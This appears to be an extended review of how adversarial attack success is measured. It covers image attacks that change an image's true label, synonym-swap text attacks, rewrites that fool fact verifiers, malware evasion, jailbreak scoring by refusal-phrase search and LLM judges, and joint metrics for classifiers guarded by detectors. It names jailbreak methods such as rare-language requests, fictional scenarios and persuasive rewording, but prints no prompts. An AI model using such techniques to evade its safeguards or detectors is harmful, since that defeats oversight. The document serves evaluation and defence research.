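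They tested this on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, with an attack budget of 16/255. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 1,500 images, with no time limit and no explanation of the study's purpose. The set mixed clean digits, attacks that had both fooled the classifier and escaped the detectors, and attacks that had fooled an ordinary network of similar design. When the attacker had no access to the defended model's parameters, people gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the successful, undetected images. They gave the target label to 14.3% of the images that had fooled the ordinary network.

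It is unclear from the study whether 69.7% is a share of all these images or only of those on which the five people agreed. The figure also covers a small group of images. Without access to the parameters, standard PGD fooled the classifier on 28.7% of images and a version aimed at the detectors on 37.0%, and the researchers kept only the images that also went undetected. Attackers with full access fooled the classifier 69.0% of the time with the detector-aware attack, but fewer of their images looked like the target class. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues show one chosen example per class at a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, and acknowledge that attacked images do not consistently resemble the target class.

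Deflection can change a reported success rate considerably. Suppose 20 of 100 attacked digits fool the classifier and escape the detectors, and people read 14 of those 20 as the target digit. The joint success rate is 20%, but only 6% of the attacks made the system misread what the image shows. Whether the other 14 are harmless depends on what the label is for. If a delivery company uses the system to find the actual number of a house, and the house is number 0, the parcel still goes to the wrong door when everyone reads the attacked image as 8. The stated ground truth is then the number on the door, however people read the image.

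Attacks on ordinary benchmarks can also change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. The people also marked their confidence in each answer as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This made 727 images, or 28%, invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the image now seemed to show another class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

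A benchmark that keeps the original labels counts a classifier as wrong when it labels these images the way people do. Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% on the attacked test set. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that networks would level off near 90%, based on how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. Their network is therefore about 17 points below human performance on this benchmark, though it is 26 points below a perfect score. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the average person's to 96.46%.

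The 90% ceiling is less certain than the match between the two estimates suggests. It depends on three raters, all from the team, and nobody checked the images that the network had classified correctly. About a third of the human shortfall would also remain without the attack. A score of 90.46% means that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Their accuracy on these images was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean versions too.

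How many attacked images become invalid also depends on the model under attack. An undefended network changes its answer after small alterations that don't change what people see in the picture. A robust network resists most of these, and the alterations that still work tend to make the picture resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. It is therefore less safe to assume that the true label survives a change of 8/255 when the model is more robust.

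*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a later case, involving a defence that Fort had helped design. The defence combines predictions made at several image resolutions. Attacks within 8/255 changed its answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on another. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the new labels. This shows that people can agree with a changed prediction, but two images and one audience give little evidence of how often they do.

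A picture that fools people doesn't show that the defence is strong, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) cut the same defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 72% to 11%, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, from 48% to 14%. It cites an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also produced interpretable alterations and turned out to be weak. If 28% of the successful CIFAR-10 attacks were invalid, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, excluding them from the count would raise the 11% only to about 15%.

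Fort's note was mainly about a different kind of invalid attack, one that exceeds its perturbation budget. An earlier evaluation had reported near-zero accuracy for the defence, but the evaluation's program started each new round from the already altered image. The changes accumulated over as many as 20 rounds and could reach 160/255, twenty times the stated budget. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence. An attack must stay within its budget, and a program can check this exactly for every image, which it can't do for the true label.

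### Text that loses its meaning

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images, because a reader can see any changed word and one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful text attack as one that fools the model and meets a set of constraints, which may concern meaning, grammar, the number of edited characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The constraints that apply depend on the attack's purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people sharing an illegal document may not mind obvious edits as long as the content survives.

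An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its true label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the true label.

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In one TextFooler example, a film review that praised a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" became one about a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which fits the new sentence. People rated whether the attacks had preserved the meaning of texts, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack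 than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

They then made TextFooler's constraints stricter and left its search method alone. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the altered sentence had to score at least 0.98 for similarity to the original, and a grammar checker screened every change. Against BERT, success rates collapsed:

| Dataset | Task | Success rate before | Success rate after |
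|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Opinion of long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Opinion of business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Opinion of single sentences about films | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Average meaning ratings on the three review datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The limit on word similarity reduced attack success the most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to just 15.0%. The high original rates therefore came largely from a loose standard for synonyms.

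However, invalid attacks account for only part of the fall in the success rate. An automatic threshold also blocks some good substitutions, and a search designed for the stricter rules might find more attacks that satisfy them. The lower rates reflect only the attacks this method could find, so more valid attacks may exist.

The constraints also determined which attack looked better. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the two attacks used different constraints as well as different search methods. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It was far slower, needing about 4,432 queries to the model under the strict constraints, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated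 a wider range of text attacks and found that most fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

### False claims that stop being false

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, so checks on grammar and individual words catch less. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on fact verifiers, which are classifiers that decide whether given evidence supports or refutes a claim. The attacker starts with a false claim that the verifier correctly refutes and rewrites it so that the verifier no longer does. The rewritten claim must still assert the same falsehood.

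In one fact-checking example, the claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. The language model Mistral-7B rewrote the claim with the year 2007, and the verifier no longer classified it as refuted. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite corrected the error. GPT-4.1's rewrite also changed the verifier's prediction, but it kept the incorrect year, 2010.

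AtomEval tests validity by splitting each claim into small factual units, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as a date, a quantity or the word "only". A language model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another checks whether each unit of the original claim still follows from the rewrite. Separate rules compare dates, quantities and similar details. The rewrite fails if even one original unit is missing. This check, which Cen and colleagues call a gate, works in only one direction, so a rewrite may add material as long as the original falsehood remains.

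They took 400 refuted claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, and had the two language models rewrite each one in five styles. The verifiers were versions of Gemma-7B and BERT trained for the task. The rates cover only the claims each verifier correctly refuted before the rewriting, 375 for Gemma and 331 for BERT. "Raw" counts every rewrite the verifier did not refute, and "valid" counts those that also passed the gate.

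| Style of rewriting | Rewritten by | Gemma, raw | Gemma, valid | BERT, raw | BERT, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Conversational wording | Mistral-7B | 40.5% | 4.8% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Complex, multi-part claims | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| Complex, multi-part claims | Mistral-7B | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
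| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% | 8.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Mixed facts | Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 4.3% | 58.6% | 14.2% |
| Details left out | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Details left out | Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Unsupported details added | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Unsupported details added | Mistral-7B | 41.9% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 12.7% |

Mistral's rewrites that omit details have the highest raw rate against Gemma and the lowest valid rate. They changed the verdict on 294 claims, but only one of those rewrites kept the original falsehood. Removing the detail that made a claim false often leaves nothing for the evidence to refute, so the verifier's new answer can be correct.

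The comparison between the two rewriting models also changes. Against BERT, Mistral's complex claims have a higher raw rate than GPT-4.1's (90.0% versus 57.1%) but a lower valid rate (15.1% versus 51.7%). The comparison between verifiers changes too, since each is more vulnerable in five of the ten rows by raw rate, but BERT is more vulnerable in eight by valid rate.

Simpler filters did not catch the same problems. Cen and colleagues discarded rewrites with low sentence similarity to the original. For GPT-4.1's rewrites with details left out, this reduced the rate against Gemma only from 41.1% to 40.3%, still far above the valid rate of 2.1%. A sentence with the wrong year is still very similar to one with the right year. Filtering out unnatural wording removed few of the invalid rewrites in some other styles, because language models write fluently whether or not they keep the facts.

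In a smaller test, an editor model restored the missing content in 40 rewrites that had fooled a verifier but failed the gate. All 40 then passed the gate, but only nine still fooled the verifier, seven with BERT as the verifier and two with Gemma. Most of the 40 rewrites seem to have fooled the verifier because they changed the meaning.

### Malware and machine-written text

A malware classifier is itself a detector. The attacker wants it to label a file "harmless" when the file still does damage. Altering a file can easily stop it from running, and "harmless" is then the correct label. An attack is therefore valid only if the altered program still runs and does what the original did.

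Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious files, the classifier labels 90 of them "harmless", and 30 of those 90 still work. The evasion rate is 90%, but the valid success rate is 30%. The usual way to check whether an altered file still works is to run it and the original on an isolated machine and compare their behaviour. Starting without an error is weaker evidence than performing the same harmful action, so a study needs to report which it tested. The check can also count working malware as broken, since some malware stays inactive when it detects a test machine.

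For machine-written text, unlike images or malware, the true label depends on who wrote the passage. If one program rewrites another program's essay, the result is still machine-written, however much the meaning changes. The limit on rewriting therefore has to come from the attacker's purpose rather than the true label. A student who needs an essay on the French Revolution gains nothing from a passage that escapes detection because it has become nonsense or changed topic, so a valid attack keeps the passage's meaning and, for most purposes, its quality. If a person rewrites the passage by hand, the true label itself becomes doubtful, and "human" may be a defensible answer.

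The AtomEval results suggest that a sentence-similarity score, though convenient, is not enough to check that meaning is preserved in passages where names, dates or quantities matter.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Because the model replies in free text, evaluators need a rule for deciding which replies count as successful attacks. The simplest rule is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and record a success if there are none. Like counting changed labels, this detects a change in the model's behavior without checking whether the reply gave the attacker what they wanted.

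Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this phrase search with two other tests. One is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. The other uses the language model Qwen3-30B to score replies with the published instructions of StrongREJECT, an evaluation method that asks how useful a reply would be. With r = 1 for a refusal and r = 0 otherwise, and with specificity s and convincingness c each on a scale from 1 to 5, the published score is

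z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply scores above 0.5. A reply that does not refuse but is completely vague and unconvincing gets 1 for both specificity (s) and convincingness (c), so its overall score is zero. A reply that gets 3 on both scales has an overall score of exactly 0.5, so it also fails.

They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. These are the averages over the three models for three of the methods, and for all eight:

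| Jailbreak method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The first method ranks highest of the eight by the phrase search and lowest by the Qwen3 evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues read one selected reply from the model Vicuna for each of 50 requests, and 31 of the replies only translated the request back into English. Those replies were not refusals, but they contained nothing harmful.

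The tests differ in more than strictness. For fictional scenarios, the success rate is 0% under the trained classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 evaluator. For persuasive rewording on Vicuna, it is 100% under the Qwen3 evaluator and 92% under the phrase search, so a reply can contain a refusal phrase and still receive a high score for usefulness. The phrase search therefore does not give a reliable upper limit on the success rate.

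None of the three columns is the true success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to validate the Qwen3 evaluator, and Qwen3 also wrote the persuasive prompts, so its evaluations may have favoured that method. In a separate experiment, one person read the replies informally and judged that the attack succeeded on about 42% of requests, while the Qwen3 evaluator counted 50% and the phrase search counted 100%. This suggests that the Qwen3 evaluator was much closer to the true rate than the phrase search, but one person's informal judgment cannot establish its accuracy.

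*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on a larger scale. It collected human ratings of 6,642 replies that one judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. People rated each reply from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but swaps their percentages, printing 78% and 22%. The counts are probably right, and only about 22% of the flagged replies harmful, because the paper also reports that the number of replies fell as the rating rose.

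The researchers then tested four other judges on a set of replies that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy varied with the attack and the model. On replies to unaltered requests, a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

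These results cover only replies that one judge had already flagged, so they do not show that judges are close to guessing on all replies. The set leaves out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify, and its harmless replies are all ones that an automated judge had already misread. The human raters also judged replies by willingness to comply, and counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work. A judge that labels replies by whether they contain usable information could differ from the raters and still be correct by its own standard.

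Judge errors can change how attacks rank. The Best-of-N attack generates many replies and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. More replies give the judge more chances to flag a harmless one, which the attack then keeps. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, so it may score some attacks too low.

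A jailbreak that changes a model's reply is not a successful attack if the request was acceptable to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

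### Errors in the validity judgments

Counting changed labels is exact, but deciding which changes are successful attacks requires judgement, and people disagree about, for example, whether a blurred horse is still a horse. The amount of disagreement varies a great deal. For AtomEval, two experts judged 400 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and their agreement before discussion was κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 ratings by outside labellers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

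Images can be harder to judge because people mislabel even unaltered ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes a set of crowd labels for the clean CIFAR-10 training images, with three labels per image. A label picked at random from the three is wrong about 17% to 18% of the time. A study that asked one person about each attacked image and rejected every image whose new label differed from the original would therefore reject about a sixth of them even if nobody had altered them. Several raters per image and unaltered controls reduce this problem. Tramèr and colleagues used both in their study of digits, and no unaltered digit met their condition for a changed label.

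An evaluation without a validity check implicitly judges every attack valid. In the AtomEval sample, the experts considered 180 of the 400 rewrites valid, so that assumption would be right 45% of the time, while the automatic gate agreed with the experts on 87.5% of rewrites. For CIFAR-10, the benefit of checking is less clear. Treating every successful attack as valid would have been wrong for 28% of those that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, but relying on a single crowd label could be wrong nearly as often, because attacked images are harder to label than clean ones.

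If the error rates of a judge are known, it is possible to calculate their effect. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The AtomEval gate accepted 170 of the 180 valid rewrites and 40 of the 220 invalid ones, so TPR is 94.4% and FPR is 18.2%. With α = 45%, the formula gives 52.5%, which is the share the gate accepted. The gate's errors raised the measured share of valid rewrites above the true 45%, so in this sample they cannot explain why so many raw successes disappeared.

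Solving the formula for α gives a corrected rate, (measured − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This correction is valid only if the error rates fit the attack. For Mistral's rewrites with details left out, the gate accepted one of 294 raw successes against Gemma. With an FPR of 18.2%, it should have accepted more than 50 even if all of them were invalid. The corrected rate would therefore be negative, so the gate must have a lower FPR on this kind of rewrite than on average.

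A judge that makes different errors on two systems can also make them appear to differ in safety when they don't. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Their figures imply that the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe. For this reason, they recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

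Using several judges does not necessarily solve the problem. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Because the judges share many errors, a majority vote can repeat them, and agreement among judges cannot replace a sample of human labels.

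## Success against a classifier guarded by a detector

Adding a detector changes what an attacker has to achieve. If the system discards every input that the detector rejects, a wrong label matters only when the detector also accepts the input. An attacked input can have four outcomes:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | The system gives a right answer | The system withholds a right answer |
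| Label wrong | The system gives a wrong answer | The system withholds a wrong answer |

The dog photograph that passes the detector and keeps the label "dog" belongs in the upper left cell. An attacker who wants a wrong answer succeeds only in the lower left cell.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, noted that earlier evaluations measured how often attacks changed the label and how well the detector caught them, but not how often an image both changed the label and evaded the detector. They also observed that an ordinary ROC curve does not count attacks that fail to change the label in a system's favor. A robust classifier with a mediocre detector can therefore look worse than a fragile classifier with a slightly better detector.

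### Measures of joint success

In the notation used so far, the joint success rate of an untargeted attack at threshold φ is

J(φ) = (1/n) · Σ 1[ C(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and g(x′ᵢ) ≤ φ ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes C(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ. Several papers use a version of this formula, but their names, thresholds and label conditions differ.

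Malinin and Gales score each image by the classifier's uncertainty and call it "positive" when the system accepts it, that is, when the uncertainty is below the threshold. Most work on detectors instead calls an input "positive" when the detector flags it as an attack. Their "true positive rate" is therefore the share of clean images accepted, and their "false positive rate" is the joint success rate.

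They quote the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images rejected. In their CIFAR-10 tests, two iterative attacks that ignored the detector exceeded 90% against an ordinary network. At that threshold, the detector would also reject more than 90% of clean images, making it unusable. At a usable, looser threshold, the attacks would succeed at least as often because the detector would reject fewer images. Their best defence, a network trained to be uncertain about attacked and unfamiliar images, limited the same attacks to a peak of 15%. The corresponding rate at 5% false positives would likewise be at least 15%. The threshold also changes with each attack and perturbation size, so the quoted rates do not describe one detector at one setting.

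Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, use the term "undetected rate" and set the detection threshold at a 5% false positive rate. They object to judging a detector by its detection rate alone, because an attack that fails to fool the classifier does not need to be caught. Their detector compares each image with a reconstruction of it, as in their later study of deflected attacks.

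They compared three networks on MNIST. One was a capsule network, whose units output vectors that describe a feature as well as registering its presence. The other two were ordinary convolutional networks, one redrawing the image only from features assigned to the predicted class and the other from all the features in a layer. Each cell gives the share of untargeted attacks that fooled the classifier, followed by the share that also escaped the detector:

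| Attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 11% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| PGD | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% / 19% | 100% / 28% | 100% / 63% |
| PGD aimed at classifier and detector | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 70.5% |

PGD defeats all three networks when judged by success rate, but none when judged by undetected rate. Against the capsule network, the detector-aware version, which is aimed at both the classifier and the detector, fools the classifier less often than plain PGD but is far more effective against the complete system. Which convolutional network looks safer also depends on the attack. The one using only the predicted class did better against Carlini-Wagner and worse against the detector-aware attack, although the two were close when that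 attack was targeted (68.1% and 71.2%).

The undetected rate also counts images that the network misclassified before any attack. On unaltered MNIST digits, this rate was 0.2% to 0.4%, which is negligible here but would not be for a less accurate classifier.

Bryniarski and colleagues measure success with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that reach the target class and escape a detector set to a false positive rate of N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of images reached the target class and the detector caught none, or that all of them reached it and the detector caught 6%. They report SR@5 and SR@50, and describe a 50% false positive rate as an extreme setting that would halve the model's accuracy.

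The extreme setting can still distinguish attacks that look nearly identical at 5%. Against the honeypot defence with a budget of 0.01, one version of the attack had an SR@5 of 100% and an SR@50 of 93%, while another had an SR@5 of 99.8% and an SR@50 of 50.5%.

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, calculate an attack success rate under detection as a product:

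success under detection = false negative rate × attack success rate

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. Multiplying it by the share of attacks that fool the classifier gives the joint success rate only if the false negative rate is calculated over attacks that fooled the classifier. Otherwise, the false negative rate also counts images that evaded the detector but were still classified correctly.

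Their results show why both factors matter. These are the figures for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a detector that examines only the image's frequencies:

| Budget (L∞) | Fooled the classifier | Missed by the detector | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

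The attacker does best at 1/255. Larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect. An attacker allowed 8/255 may also use 1/255, so the 0.0% in the first row would overstate the system's security at 8/255. The comparison is not exact, because Lorenz and colleagues appear to have trained a separate detector for each budget.

Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score with these figures instead of a false positive rate. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of rejections that were attacks. At 1/255 it is 70.8%. If half the test images were clean, that score implies that the detector rejected about 41% of the clean ones, in which case few people could use the detector that produced the 11.3% figure.

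The main differences between the measures are these:

| Source | Label condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malinin and Gales | Prediction changed, or target reached | Joint success equals the share of clean images rejected |
| Qin and colleagues | Label wrong, or target reached | 5% false positives |
| Bryniarski and colleagues | Target reached | N% false positives, usually 5% and 50% |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Classifier fooled | Set by the trained detector, false positive rate not given |

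A targeted measure can make a system look safer than it is. As Malinin and Gales point out, an attack aimed at "ship" counts as a failure if the classifier outputs "truck", but the operator still has a wrong answer. The operator usually does not know which class the attacker wanted.

### Three attacks on the same thousand images

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean images correctly, and three attackers each alter all of them. Attack A targets only the detector, attack B only the classifier, and attack C both. The counts are invented:

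| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 120 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Not rejected | 950 | 60 | 800 |
| Misclassified and not rejected | 100 | 60 | 620 |
| Evasion rate | 95.0% | 6.0% | 80.0% |
| Conditional evasion rate | 83.3% | 6.0% | 88.6% |
| Joint success rate | 10.0% | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| System robust accuracy | 90.0% | 94.0% | 38.0% |

The evasion rate is the fraction of all 1,000 images that the detector did not reject. The conditional evasion rate is the fraction of misclassified images that the detector did not reject, which is 100/120 for attack A.

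Attack C is by far the most damaging, although attack A has the highest evasion rate and attack B the highest misclassification rate. Of the 950 images that attack A gets past the detector, the classifier still labels 850 correctly. Attack B fools the classifier every time, but the detector stops 94% of its images.

Conditional evasion ranks the attacks correctly here, but it makes A and C look similar. Their rates are 83.3% and 88.6%, although C produces more than six times as many wrong answers. The conditional rate measures only how often an attack that has fooled the classifier also gets past the detector, so describing the whole system also requires the misclassification rate.

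Real attacks show the same pattern. *TriScore* (2026) evaluates a detector of unfamiliar inputs and reports JOINT@5, the share of inputs that are both misclassified and undetected when the detector's false positive rate is 5%. On the image network Swin-T, JOINT@5 was 16.3% for an attack that ignored the detector. It rose to 99.3% when evading the detector was added to the attack's objective with a weight of 0.5, but was only 21.6% with a weight of 4. Across four networks, the best weight gave 86% to 99%, compared with 16% to 77% for the attack on the classifier alone.

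### Bounds when a paper reports the rates separately

Many papers give the misclassification rate M and the evasion rate E but not the joint rate J. If M and E are measured on the same attacked images, they still bound J.

The sum M + E counts the images that did both twice. The share that did at least one is therefore M + E − J, which cannot exceed 1, so J must be at least M + E − 1. J also cannot be negative, or larger than either M or E. Together these conditions give

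max(0, M + E − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(M, E)

For attack A, with M = 12% and E = 95%, the joint rate must be between 7% and 12%. For attack C it must be between 50% and 70%. For attack B it must be exactly 6%, because every image was misclassified, including the 6% that escaped the detector.

The distance between the bounds is the smallest of M, E, 1 − M and 1 − E. The bounds are therefore tightest when either rate is close to 0% or 100%, and loosest when both are 50%, in which case the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

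It is tempting to multiply M by E instead. That is correct if E is really the conditional evasion rate, as in the formula from Lorenz and colleagues. If E covers all attacked images, the product assumes that misclassification and evasion are independent, which they generally are not. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested this with a detector attached to three adversarially trained classifiers. Their figures, converted into attack rates, are:

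| Misclassified (M) | Not rejected (E) | Bounds on J | M × E | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 27.9% | 21.0% to 27.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |
| 87.3% | 36.3% | 23.6% to 36.3% | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| 44.1% | 27.0% | 0% to 27.0% | 11.9% | 16.9% |

Multiplying the separate rates overestimates the attacker's success in the first two rows and underestimates it in the third. The errors range from 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points, and their direction cannot be predicted from those rates.

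In the third row, the detector rejected 73% of the attacked images, but only 27.2% of the attacked images were both misclassified and rejected. The classifier had labelled the remaining rejected images (45.8% of those attacked) correctly, so rejecting them prevented no wrong answers.

### Correct answers that the detector rejects

System robust accuracy, defined as one minus the joint success rate, counts all of those withheld answers in the defender's favour. It also doesn't measure performance on clean images. A system whose detector rejects every input never gives an answer, yet its joint success rate is zero and its system robust accuracy is 100%.

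Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, closes the second gap. Let f(x) be the output of the whole system, either a class or the symbol ⊥ for a rejection. The robust risk with detection is

R(ε) = E[ max 1( f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} ) ]

where E is the average over clean images x with true labels y, and the maximum is over all altered versions x′ within ε of x. An image counts in the defender's favour only if the system accepts and correctly classifies the original, and then either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version. Rejecting an attacked image costs nothing, while rejecting a clean one is an error.

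Robust accuracy under this definition cannot exceed one minus the detector's false positive rate. If a detector rejects half of all clean images, those images count as errors before any attack, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

One minus the joint success rate has no such limit. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector, with a budget of 8/255, and counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. System robust accuracy was 33.70% at a false positive rate of 5%. It rose to 80.77% at a false positive rate of 50%, but at that setting the system would reject about half of all clean images.

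Their other results allow a rough conversion to Tramèr's definition. The classifier alone labels 92.49% of clean images correctly. With the detector, the system accepts and correctly labels 88.70% at the 5% setting and 48.70% at the 50% setting. It therefore accepts about 96% and 53% of the images that the classifier labels correctly. If the detector was the same in both tests, robust accuracy with detection on those images was between 30% and 34% at the first setting and between 33% and 53% at the second. The apparent gain of 47 points would then be at most 23 points, and could be close to zero.

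Few papers report Tramèr's measure directly, so he gives an upper bound on the risk from rates that they do report:

R(ε) ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error rate

One CIFAR-10 detector that Tramèr examined had a clean error rate of 5%, and missed at most 19% of attacks when it rejected at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to at most 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The true value could be higher, because the sum can count the same image more than once. An AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. Tramèr needed rates like these to compare detectors with classifiers.

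Whether a detector should be penalized for rejecting an attacked image depends on what happens next. If someone submits an altered passport photograph, the operator may want the system to reject it and call an official. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may then be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to intervene, even though the system could have read the sign correctly.

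They therefore make the cost of a rejection depend on how much the input has changed. If r is the size of the change, the cost ℓ(r) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. They test two forms:

- Step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
- Ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

The total robust loss is the average, over images, of the worst loss an attacker can cause, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ℓ(r). With α₀ = 0.1, rejecting a change of up to a tenth of the budget has a loss of 1, and rejecting a larger change has a loss of 0. With the ramp and t = 2, the loss is 0.81 for rejecting a change of a tenth of the budget and 0.25 for rejecting one of half the budget.

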